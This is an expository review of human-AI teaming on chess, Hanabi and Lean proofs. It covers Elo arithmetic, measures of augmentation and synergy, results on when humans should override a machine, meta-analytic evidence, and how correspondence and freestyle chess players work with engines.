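# Human-AI Teams on Structured Problems: Games, Proofs and Oversight

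## What a structured problem is, and how a mixed team is judged

A structured problem is a task with explicit rules, defined moves or steps, and a result that anyone can check against those rules. Examples include chess, Go and formal mathematics, in which every step of a proof must follow from stated axioms. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used such tasks as test cases since the 1950s, partly because success is easy to recognise. Machines are now stronger than the best people at many of them. In chess, the turning point came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which a player may consult a program before each move.

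A mixed team is one or more people and one or more artificial agents working towards the same result on the same problem. Such teams raise two questions. The first is whether the team does better than its strongest member would alone and, if so, what the weaker member added. The second is who can check or stop a team whose strongest member is a machine.

### What the rules settle and what they leave open

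The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and which final positions count as a win, a loss or a draw, but not which move is best. Because the game is finite, an answer exists in principle, but nobody can compute it for most positions, so players and programs work from estimates. The usual yardstick for a good move, a chess program's evaluation, is also an estimate. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 chess studies published from 2023 onwards and found that 14 of the 38 with human players measured move quality or agreement with a chess program. On that yardstick, a person who sees something the program has missed loses marks for it. Results of whole games avoid this problem but take far longer to collect.

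Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand except their own. Together they try to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, list three actions a player can take on a turn: give a hint, discard a card or play one. Suppose a player learns from a hint that one of her cards is red. The rules guarantee that the hint is true and limit how many hints the team can give, but she has to infer why her partner chose this hint now. It may mean "play that card" or "keep it for later". Partners therefore need a convention, a shared understanding of what an action signals beyond what the rules specify. Two competent players with different conventions can ruin a winnable game even if every move is legal.

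The third example is a theorem stated in Lean, a formal language for mathematics:

`theorem primes_unbounded (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

The formal statement means that for every natural number n there is a prime p larger than n. A proposed proof either passes Lean's check or fails it, regardless of how elegant or plausible it is. But Lean's rules give no reason to prove this theorem rather than any of the endless dull ones that are equally true. Passing the check also doesn't show that the formal statement captures what the mathematician had in mind.

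So "structured" describes only part of each task. A person or a machine can contribute only to the part that the rules leave open, and this part differs a good deal among the three tasks. In the first it is choosing a move, in the second it is reading a partner, and in the third it is choosing a goal and searching for a route to it.

### Engines, ratings and proof checkers

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The classical design has two parts, which Ciancarini and Pareschi trace to a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. A search runs through the available moves, the replies, and the replies to those, until it reaches a limit. An evaluation function then gives each position at the limit a number for how good it is. The engine works backwards from these numbers, assuming each side picks its best option, to calculate a value for every move it could make now, and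 plays the move with the highest value. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program of the late 2010s, learned its evaluations by playing against itself but kept an explicit search. Today's top engines, especially Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue.

Players and engines alike carry Elo ratings, numbers that predict results from the difference in strength. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score in one game is

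$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the stronger player expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and the weaker about 0.09. This is an average score and not a chance of winning: 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games would produce it too. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) works from a printed table, to which the formula is, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, a close approximation. The table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 for a 400-point gap.

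*Basic Rating Formulae*, a guide from the Irish Chess Union, gives the change in a player's rating after an event as *K* × (*A* − *E*), where *A* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. FIDE sets *K* at 20 for most established players below 2400, so such a player gains about 18 points for beating an opponent rated 400 points higher.

Ratings have two limits for comparing people with machines. First, they are relative to a pool of opponents. FIDE's list covers people registered through national federations, whereas engine ratings come mostly from games between programs, so a rating from one pool does not convert exactly to the other. Second, ratings measure large gaps in strength poorly. FIDE's table gives an expected score of 1.00 for any difference above 735 points, and when a player wins every game, the results give little indication of how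 much stronger that player is. Testing whether a person improves an engine therefore requires opponents about as strong as the engine.

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and a machine checks them. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine powerful automation with a small checker, called the kernel, that others could implement independently. Few users write proofs in the kernel's own language. Instead they use tactics, which are programs that look for a step or fill in routine detail. Each tactic has to produce a full piece of proof for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but according to the Lean manual, its bugs do not threaten the soundness of the system. This design keeps the code that everyone must trust small and well delimited, however complicated the rest becomes.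 The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, calls it the de Bruijn criterion.

This design lets a mixed team check proofs from sources it does not trust, including strangers. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, an arbitrarily complex program can produce a proof without adding to the code one must trust, provided the proof is exported in the kernel's language for checking. The kernel itself could contain errors, so a second implementation is valuable. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete alternative checker, written in Lean, which can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original. Beginners can miss gaps in a proof, because Lean lets a user mark a gap with the word `sorry` and carry on, and a later theorem that depends on the gap still displays its tick marks in the editor. The Lean manual therefore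 recommends a command that reveals such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on.

An engine's evaluation of a move and a kernel's check of a proof support very different kinds of trust. Trusting the engine is like trusting a stronger player's opinion. The kernel checks steps that somebody else found, so even a person who could never have found the proof can rely on the result, at least as to whether the formal statement follows from the axioms.

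### Ways of combining people and machines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments on human–AI combinations. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the machine's input. Centaur teams in chess work the same way, with a human who gets help from an engine but makes the final choice of move. Rejecting the engine's move and playing another is called an override.

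A designer can instead divide the task in advance. Hughes and Habli describe a team for simulated reconnaissance flights in which a program navigates, one person flies the aircraft and another takes the photographs. Such designs are rare. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with a fixed division of subtasks. In other teams control alternates. In Hanabi, for example, players take turns choosing from the same three actions. Two partners could also take turns choosing moves for the same side in chess.

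A person can also direct several programs. In freestyle chess, a format that emerged separately from Kasparov's, teams consult more than one engine and must decide which to trust when they disagree. Making that decision takes a somewhat different skill from playing chess.

In the last arrangement, the person learns from the machine and later acts alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations, selected those that were teachable and new to human play, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters, working without a program, then did better on test positions.

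Ciancarini and Pareschi sort these arrangements along two dimensions. The first is where the parts meet: inside a single program, as learned evaluation and search do in AlphaZero; between separate agents who keep their own roles, as in a freestyle team; or in a joint decision process so tightly coupled that the contributions are hard to separate, which they call Centaurian integration. The second is time. Contributions are synchronic if they go into the same decision and diachronic if one party first changes what the other knows, as in the lessons from AlphaZero. A Centaur cannot be diachronic by definition, because the coupling ends with the shared decision. The scheme distinguishes cases that are all called "hybrid", but the two researchers added it after coding their 84 studies and did not test whether others would sort the cases the same way. They also leave open whether players in Kasparov's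 format were ever tightly coupled with a program or simply consulted it and then decided alone.

Hughes and Habli use the psychology of human teams to classify 54 studies by how members depend on one another's work, whether roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one program recommends and one person decides. Another 11 studies have teams of three or more members with distinct roles, and six have pairs with distinct roles who go back and forth. In seven more, people and programs do the same job, four times in pairs and three times in larger groups. They argue that a lesson about sharing leadership between equals is unlikely to apply to a person advised by a program.

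They also doubt whether "team" is the right word. Common definitions require the program to act as a team member, and the people and the program to have unique, complementary capabilities. The 18 advisers look more like tools, and the seven teams with interchangeable roles lack the unique capabilities. Applied strictly, these definitions would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%. Hughes and Habli go further and ask whether it helps to describe software in terms made for people at all, since a generous reader could find "interdependence" in a calculator. Their sample is narrow because they included only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and it contains Hanabi but no chess. Their objection to the word still holds, but it matters little for the study of performance, which is calculated the same way whether the program is a colleague or a tool.

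### Augmentation, synergy and the three baselines

Let *P*(*H*) be the performance of the human alone on some measure, *P*(*A*) that of the machine alone, and *P*(*H*+*A*) that of the two together. Ciancarini and Pareschi write the two quantities of interest as

$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H{+}A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H{+}A) - \max\{P(H),\, P(A)\}$$

Augmentation is the team's gain over the unaided human. Synergy is its gain over whichever member is better alone, and many papers call positive synergy complementarity. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, since the better member is at least as good as the human.

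Augmentation and synergy can differ widely, as they did in an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. People alone identified the reviews correctly 55% of the time, the program alone 73%, and people with the program's advice 69%. Augmentation was therefore 69 − 55 = +14 percentage points, and synergy was 69 − 73 = −4. The advice helped people a great deal, but the program was more accurate without them. The same researchers ran the experiment with pictures of birds. There people scored 81%, the program again 73%, and the combination 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. The hotel team thus ranks above the bird team on augmentation but below it on synergy.

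The average result across the 106 experiments follows the same pattern as the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues found average augmentation of 0.64 and average synergy of −0.23, both measured in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in means as a multiple of the spread between participants. Individual results vary widely, and few of the tasks resemble chess or theorem proving. The researchers found signs that studies with positive augmentation are more likely to be published, so 0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs for synergy.

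A study therefore needs to score the human alone, the machine alone and the team on the same measure. If it omits the machine alone, it can report a large gain for a team that the software would have beaten by itself. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, this omission is common in work on generative AI. A study that omits the human alone may show that the team beats the machine, but not whether the person was already better than the machine. Few chess studies make the full comparison. Of the 84 that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated synergy or complementarity, and none of those seven involved a language model. The number with all three baselines may be lower still, because the coding did not separate synergy from augmentation.

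The machine baseline should be the engine alone, with the same hardware and thinking time as the engine inside the team. Where a person directs several programs, the fair baseline is the best of them, or a simple automatic vote among them if that is stronger. Some outcomes, such as what a grandmaster has learned, have no machine baseline, so only augmentation can be measured. Where law or safety requires a human decision, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible target, because the machine alone is not an option.

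Even positive synergy can be misleading. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the criterion is purely relative. A person who errs 60% of the time and a program that errs 55% of the time meet it if they err 50% of the time together. The criterion also ignores the size of the gain and the hours of attention it took, which is a serious problem if a team needs a week for what the program does in a minute. They also object that synergy can be established only once the right answers are known, so it cannot guide a decision while someone is making it. This is true of a chess move but much less so of a proof in Lean, because the kernel can check a finished proof on the spot, whoever found it, and a team can discard a bad suggestion before it does any harm.

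## When a weaker human can improve a stronger machine

A person can improve a machine that gets more answers right than they do, if the two make different mistakes and the person steps in at the right times. A simple count shows how often the person has to be right.

### Corrected errors minus spoiled answers

Take a set of questions with one right answer each. The machine answers, the human may override it, and the answer that stands at the end is the team's. Questions that the machine and the team both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between their scores. The whole difference comes from machine errors that the human corrects and right machine answers that the human spoils:

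$$P(H{+}A) - P(A) = \Pr(\text{machine wrong, team right}) - \Pr(\text{machine right, team wrong})$$

Here *P* is the share of right answers. When the machine is the stronger member, the left-hand side is the team's synergy.

Suppose a machine gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a human working alone gets 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the human has the same 70% chance of being right whether or not the machine is. On average the questions then divide as follows:

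| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Machine wrong | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The human and the machine disagree in 32 cases, and the machine is right in 28.5 of them. In another 1.5 cases both are wrong, but they give the same answer because the questions are yes-or-no, so nothing alerts the human to the error. If the human never overrides the machine, the team scores 95. Overriding it in every disagreement corrects 3.5 errors but introduces 28.5 new ones, which lowers the team's score to 70, the human's own score. Overriding it only in the disagreements where it is wrong would raise the team's score to 98.5.

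A human who fixes all 3.5 correctable errors can spoil at most 3.5 of the 28.5 right answers, or about 12%, before the team does worse than the machine alone. One who fixes only half of the errors can spoil at most 1.75, or 6%. To improve on the machine, this human must be more than eight times as likely to override it in a disagreement where it is wrong as in one where it is right (28.5/3.5 ≈ 8.1). Disagreement alone is poor evidence of a machine error, since the human is right in only 11% of disagreements. To justify an override, the human needs a reason specific to the case that raises the chance of being right above one half.

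Even if the errors are not independent, the questions that only the machine gets right always outnumber those that only the human gets right by the gap in accuracy, here 25 questions. If the human were right on all five of the machine's errors, overriding the machine could correct five answers and spoil 30. If the human shared all five errors, it could correct none and spoil 25. Making different errors therefore raises the team's highest possible score from 95 to as much as 100, but the human still has to tell the few good overrides from the many bad ones.

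In Lean, the kernel does this sorting, so a team can submit the human's proof and fall back on the machine's work if the kernel rejects it. A bad suggestion wastes time but does no other harm. Chess has no such check for most positions, and a player cannot take a move back. Chess mistakes also differ in size, so the identity for chess has to add up the expected points gained and lost through overrides.

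### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule for settling disagreements by confidence, such as following whoever is more confident, comes with a guarantee. They consider two or more agents who answer yes-or-no questions by giving a probability of "yes". Each agent is calibrated, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%. A deterministic rule takes only these probabilities and returns yes or no, and its success is measured by the share of answers it gets right.

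Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. This is a very low bar, and yet they show that a rule *C* can clear it only if there is one agent *k* such that

$$C(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \mathrm{round}(p_k) \quad \text{whenever every } p_i \text{ lies strictly between 0 and 1}$$

A reliable rule always follows the same agent $k$, with one fixed answer for the case where $p_k$ is exactly ½. Any rule that combines the agents will, in some setting, do worse than every one of them.

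A small example shows how "follow the more confident" can fail. Take 32 questions of three types:

| Questions | Right answer | Human's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.4 | yes |
| 27 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.4 | yes |

Both agents are calibrated. The answer is yes for 27 of the 30 questions to which the human gives 0.9, and for two of the five to which the machine gives 0.4. Alone, the human gets 29 right and the machine 30. The rule gets 29, because it follows the human on the three questions in the top row. If we add another 32 questions with the roles swapped, each agent alone gets 59 of the 64 right and the rule gets 58. The rule does worse than either agent because the human's 0.9 is accurate on average, but the answer is always no when the machine gives 0.4 to the same question.

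For any rule that does not always follow one agent, the proof builds a setting in which the rule does worse than every agent. For each agent *k*, some combination of the agents' probabilities must lead the rule to a different answer from the one *k* favours. The proof uses a trap question on which the rule's answer to that combination is wrong, and one other type of question for each agent, on which the same answer is right. Each agent recognises every type except the trap and its own, which it cannot tell apart. Peng and colleagues choose how common each type is so that each agent's calibrated probability on the trap matches the one in the combination. The rule then gets every trap question wrong. Each agent gets either the trap or its own type wrong, whichever is rarer, so no agent does worse than the rule and agent *k* does strictly better. Mixing these settings in equal parts, one for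 each *k*, makes the rule do worse than every agent.

Synergy is still possible under the theorem, but calibration alone cannot guarantee it, because an unlucky mix of questions is always possible. The theorem covers only questions with two possible answers, scored as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that it does not obviously extend to questions with more options, such as the choice of a chess move, and that under squared error, averaging the agents' probabilities is enough to do no worse than the worst agent.

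There is one exception, which is important for structured problems. When a calibrated agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is never wrong, so following it is always safe. One member can therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A proof that the kernel has accepted comes close to this certainty, as does a forced checkmate that a player has worked out against every reply. A confidence of 95% is not enough, and neither is a person's feeling of certainty if it is sometimes misplaced.

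### The conditions for synergy, and seven clinical data sets

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study final decisions that may depend on anything about the case, including information only the human has. Their Human Correction condition holds if, among the cases where the final decision follows the human against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right. Their Algorithmic Correction condition holds if, among the cases where the decision follows the machine against the human, the human is wrong more often than right. If the team always keeps an answer both members agree on, the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for synergy. When the machine is more accurate than the human, Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient.

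They also cover teams that sometimes reject an answer both members gave. Write $\Pr(101)$ for the probability that the human is right, the machine wrong and the final decision right, and so on in that order. Synergy then holds exactly when

$$\Pr(001) + \Pr(101) > \Pr(010) + \Pr(110)$$

$$\Pr(001) + \Pr(011) > \Pr(100) + \Pr(110)$$

The upper line follows from the gain identity, because a team beats the machine alone only when corrected errors outnumber spoiled answers. The lower line makes the same comparison against the human alone. These conditions restate the definition of synergy, so they cannot predict it, but they show where to look for the cause when a team fails.

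Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of medical data. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below add up the published counts of individual judgements according to the identity.

| Data set | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Machine errors corrected | Right machine answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
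| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1,199 | 424 |

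Synergy appeared in the three studies where the clinicians alone were slightly better than the machine. It did not appear in any of the four where the machine was better, so none of the seven is an example of a weaker human improving a stronger machine.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the four teams failed because clinicians overrode the machine too often. This explanation fits better than the one the paper gives, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it. In the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the machine was wrong kept their answer about 85 to 91% of the time, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, which achieved synergy. But clinicians who had been wrong when the machine was right also kept their answer in 59 to 84% of cases, compared with 23% in the colorectal study and 19% for the spinal X-rays. Having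 to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer may have encouraged them to keep their wrong answers.

All seven data sets are clinical, and in five of them the machine was simulated. The machine's lead was never more than 11 points, far smaller than an engine's lead over a chess player. The conditions apply to any yes-or-no task, but players or mathematicians could meet them at quite different rates.

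### Deferral

Deferral uses a rule to decide whether the human or the machine answers each question, whereas an override depends on a person's judgement when the two disagree. Suppose that the 100 questions consist of 90 ordinary ones and ten unusual ones. The machine gets all 90 ordinary questions right but only five of the unusual ones, while the human gets 62 of the ordinary ones and eight of the unusual ones right. Their totals are 95 and 70, as before, but a rule that sends only the unusual questions to the human scores 90 + 8 = 98. This requires recognising which questions are unusual, but not spotting individual machine errors.

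The rule needs a way to recognise the type before anyone knows the answer, and knowledge of how well each member does on it. According to Peng and colleagues, a guarantee requires data on the joint behaviour of the two members, meaning past cases with the human's answer, the machine's answer and the right answer. Their theorem shows why the machine's confidence cannot replace such data. If the rule mistakenly sends ten ordinary questions to the human as well, the team loses about three points, which cancels the whole gain.

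The human must also be better on some type of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a 2022 result by Donahue and colleagues showing that synergy cannot occur if one member does at least as well as the other on every type of case and the team's performance on each type lies between the two. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, reports that Liu and colleagues tested teams on three difficult tasks in 2021. The teams did not beat the machine alone even on cases unlike anything in its training data, where people might seem likely to do better.

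The data also go out of date. If a new version of the machine gets nine of the ten unusual questions right, it scores 99 alone, and following the old rule lowers the team's score to 98. A team whose machine improves every few months has to keep testing whether its human still has a speciality. This is difficult in chess, because judging which member chose the better move requires a reference stronger than both.

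Ferrario would set a stricter standard, at least if high stakes call for it. The team would have to beat an imaginary judge who picks the better of the human's and the machine's answers in every case. A deferral scheme only chooses between those two answers, so it can never meet this standard. The standard is a sensible test of whether discussion produced something that neither member had. It is too strict for deciding whether to keep the human, because nobody can pick the better answer every time without already knowing which one is right.

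### What the experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the largest body of evidence with all three baselines. It drew 370 effect sizes from experiments in 74 papers, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and selected from 5,126. Average augmentation was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

Average synergy was +0.46 where people alone outperformed the machine and −0.54 where the machine outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. In the identity's terms, weaker humans have more of the machine's right answers to spoil and may also be worse at recognising them. The studies did not directly measure how well people recognised right answers, so that part remains a hypothesis.

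Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions among fixed options, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes, and +0.19 for tasks in which people created open-ended content. The second average rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Choosing a chess move resembles the first kind of task, while writing a proof is more like the second. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

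Results varied enormously among the experiments behind these averages. *Confirmation bias* points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues recoded all 74 papers for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that the typical participant had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 in those conditions, compared with −0.17 without feedback, and was higher still (+0.30) where people also saw the machine's explanations. This evidence is weak because both positive estimates are compatible with zero and no study varied feedback experimentally.

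It is still a fair objection to applying the averages to chess, where players get feedback for years. But learning can help in two ways. A person may learn to leave a better machine alone, which at most brings the team up to the machine's level, or may learn to recognise the machine's errors, which is the only way the team can exceed that level. In the three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues found the first kind of learning, with participants moving towards the better-performing machine when they had informative signals.

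In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents find and code the studies, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the machine alone, so the synergy estimate rests on much less data. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments but stays clearly negative. Teams that divided the work into separate subtasks showed more synergy than teams that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues call that comparison exploratory, because such teams may have differed in other respects. The researchers themselves checked the automated coding on 30 papers at each stage, so it may still contain errors.

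### Does the human become a source of error?

The arithmetic supports a broader argument against human intervention. Keep the human at 70 right answers in 100, with independent errors, and let the machine improve:

| Machine's right answers in 100 | Errors the human could correct | Right answers the human could spoil | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 8 |
| 99 | 0.7 | 29.7 | 42 |
| 99.9 | 0.07 | 29.97 | 428 |

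The most the human can add shrinks towards zero, while the possible damage stays at almost 30 points. To break even, the human must be more than 400 times as likely to override the machine when it is wrong as when it is right, up from eight times. Beyond some point, a person who intervenes at all will mostly do harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) comes close to this position. It warns against keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'", and adds that people and machines that rely on the same literature and data may make the same mistakes, which would leave even fewer errors for the human to correct.

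The argument is sound for the case it describes, but it assumes that the human keeps overriding at some steady rate. Someone who learns to override very rarely will do little damage. The argument also counts all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. In the first example, if each machine error did ten times as much harm as a human one, even overriding in every disagreement would reduce the total harm, because 3.5 × 10 is more than 28.5. If the machine's remaining errors cluster in a recognisable type of case, a person can work on that type and leave the rest to the machine. People may not use these opportunities well, though, because they tend to accept a machine's output too readily.

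Another reply concedes the point about individual answers but holds that people can still contribute usefully by choosing the goals and the tools. These two choices need different treatment. Choosing tools is a decision with better and worse answers. A person who picks between two engines in each position is applying a deferral rule, and we can use the same identity to check whether this beats the better engine alone. The argument above applies to this choice too, since a program may come to pick engines better than people do. Freestyle chess tournaments tested the claim in practice.

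Goals are harder to fit into this accounting because the identity starts from a question that somebody has already chosen. A mathematician who decides which theorem is worth proving is therefore not overriding a more accurate answer, but there is also no score to show that the mathematician chooses well. To support the reply with evidence, somebody would have to judge whether the problems people choose are more worthwhile than those a machine would choose on its own.

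## Freestyle and correspondence chess: people playing with engines

### Advanced chess and the amateurs of 2005

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what he called advanced chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also search a large database of past games. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov hoped that engines would remove blunders and let players concentrate on strategy. León later held more of these events, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row before losing to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. In all of them, elite grandmasters with engines played each other and no engine played alone, so the results could show who played best with an engine but not whether a grandmaster improved on the engine's play.

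Freestyle tournaments opened the format to everyone. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them on an internet chess server, with €132,000 in prizes. Players could enter alone or as a team and consult any engines, databases and people they liked. Two American amateurs who entered as ZackS and used several engines won the first event, which many observers had expected a grandmaster to win.

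Kasparov made this result famous. In his view, weak players with ordinary computers had beaten both strong machines and strong players with machines because they had a better process for using their computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes his explanation that the two amateurs were skilled at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions, which offset the grandmasters' superior understanding of chess.

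That general claim rests on one tournament, and the rest of the series only partly supports it. The second event went to an entry built on Hydra, a dedicated chess machine from the United Arab Emirates. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed the engine Rybka, won two of the next four. Both may have won because they had better machines. Eros Riccio's record is better evidence for Kasparov's view. He won the eighth event and at least three other freestyle tournaments, which is hard to explain by luck. But he was mostly beating other people with engines, so his record doesn't show that he improved on an engine playing alone.

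A single tournament win could be luck. A team 50 Elo points stronger than its opponents would average about 0.57 points per game. If half the games are draws, that edge takes roughly 90 games to reach two standard errors, far more than a team plays in one tournament. If enough amateurs enter, one of them will also sometimes finish first by chance. Hardware, opening preparation and opponents' mistakes could also have contributed. To separate these factors from the effect of the process, an organiser would have had to enter the same engines on the same computers without human intervention.

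### How a player works with engines

Krakowski and colleagues could find no explanation of exactly how people add value in tournaments between engines, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. The fullest description of a person working with engines comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship in 2022, described his method in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023).

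Before the first move, Edwards had a month to study all of his opponents' games and look for weak opening choices. With White he avoided forcing lines, where each move leaves few sensible replies, because the opponent's engine can calculate a safe path to a draw. He preferred positions with locked pawns, where the pieces can manoeuvre behind them for a long time, even if the engine rated the position 0.00, meaning equal. He also gave up favourite openings that engines rated as inferior.

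During the game he used engines to test moves and plans, and often changed the order in which they searched. An engine cannot examine every line equally deeply, so it spends little time on a move that appears to lose material early on. A person can play that line out on the board and restart the search from a later position, so that all the computing time goes into what happens next. If the new evaluation is good, the player works backwards to check whether the opponent could have avoided that position.

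Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. At move 12 Edwards wanted to play a bishop to d3. Black traps a knight after the natural replies, and the engine rejected the idea for days. But White can then sacrifice the bishop on h7 and attack the king. When Edwards started the engine from the position after the sacrifice, it evaluated the position as winning for White at very high depth. He had written a book about this type of sacrifice, which is probably why he looked for it. Lobanov saw the danger two moves later and changed his plan, but he still lost.

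*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes a second game, between Edwards and Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, that involved a different kind of engine error. A published opening guide recommended castling, as did the engines of the time, because it left White a pawn ahead. But the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the extra pawn. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won.

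Engines differ in how they search and how they evaluate the stages of a game, so a team with several needs to know which is most reliable in the current type of position. Edwards trusts them on tactics, the short sequences of captures and threats that they calculate far better than any person. He trusts them least in the transition from the opening to the middlegame, and when they give a dozen moves the same value. In those positions he chooses moves according to a long-term plan and uses the engine to check each step for blunders. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, no judgement is necessary because tablebases, which are complete computer solutions of all such positions, give the exact result.

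These are real examples of a person correcting a machine, but Edwards chose them, and he won both games. A proper measure of synergy would also count the ideas that looked just as promising to him but turned out to be worse than the engine's move.

### The same players in three kinds of tournament

Krakowski and colleagues tested part of Kasparov's claim, that skill at chess matters less than skill at working with machines. In 2017 they collected the results of all official centaur and engine tournaments held up to then. They identified the players, some of whom had used aliases, kept those who were members of FIDE, and added their conventional games from 2000 to 2017. The sample had 112 players from 39 federations in 3,281 tournaments. The players' average rating was slightly above 1800, close to the FIDE average, while their engines averaged 3155. In the engine tournaments, people selected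 and tuned the engines, which then chose every move.

The researchers estimated how a player's rating affects the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Their model, a multinomial logistic regression, takes a draw as the reference result. For wins it has the form

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{win})}{\Pr(\text{draw})} = a + b\,R_{\text{own}} + c\,R_{\text{opponent}} + \text{controls}$$

where *R* is a human player's conventional Elo rating. A second equation of the same form covers losses. The controls include the colour of the pieces, age, federation, time limit, round and year. The table gives the estimates of *b* in both equations.

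| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the model | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Own rating: win rather than draw | 0.0048 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.0001 (*p* = 0.80) | −0.0208 (*p* = 0.60) |
| Own rating: loss rather than draw | −0.0040 (*p* < 0.001) | −0.0009 (*p* = 0.04) | −0.0273 (*p* = 0.78) |
| Share of games that end in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |

An extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of a win rather than a draw by $e^{0.48}$, or about 1.6, in conventional chess, but by only 1.01 in centaur chess. One standard deviation of rating (183 points) raises the chance of winning a conventional game by about 22 percentage points and lowers the chance of losing by 16. For centaurs, the only benefit of a higher rating is a slightly smaller chance of losing. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, at about 0.01 percentage points per rating point, though it adds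 up to nearly two percentage points over 183 rating points.

The centaur result is fairly solid, because the estimate for wins is precise enough to rule out an effect of ratings close to that in conventional chess. The engine result is much weaker. It rests on only 122 games, so the true effect could be larger than in conventional chess. The study also reports strong evidence from a Bayesian analysis that ratings have no material effect in either format. With a sample as small as the engine one, however, such an analysis can favour "no effect" largely because there is little data to contradict it.

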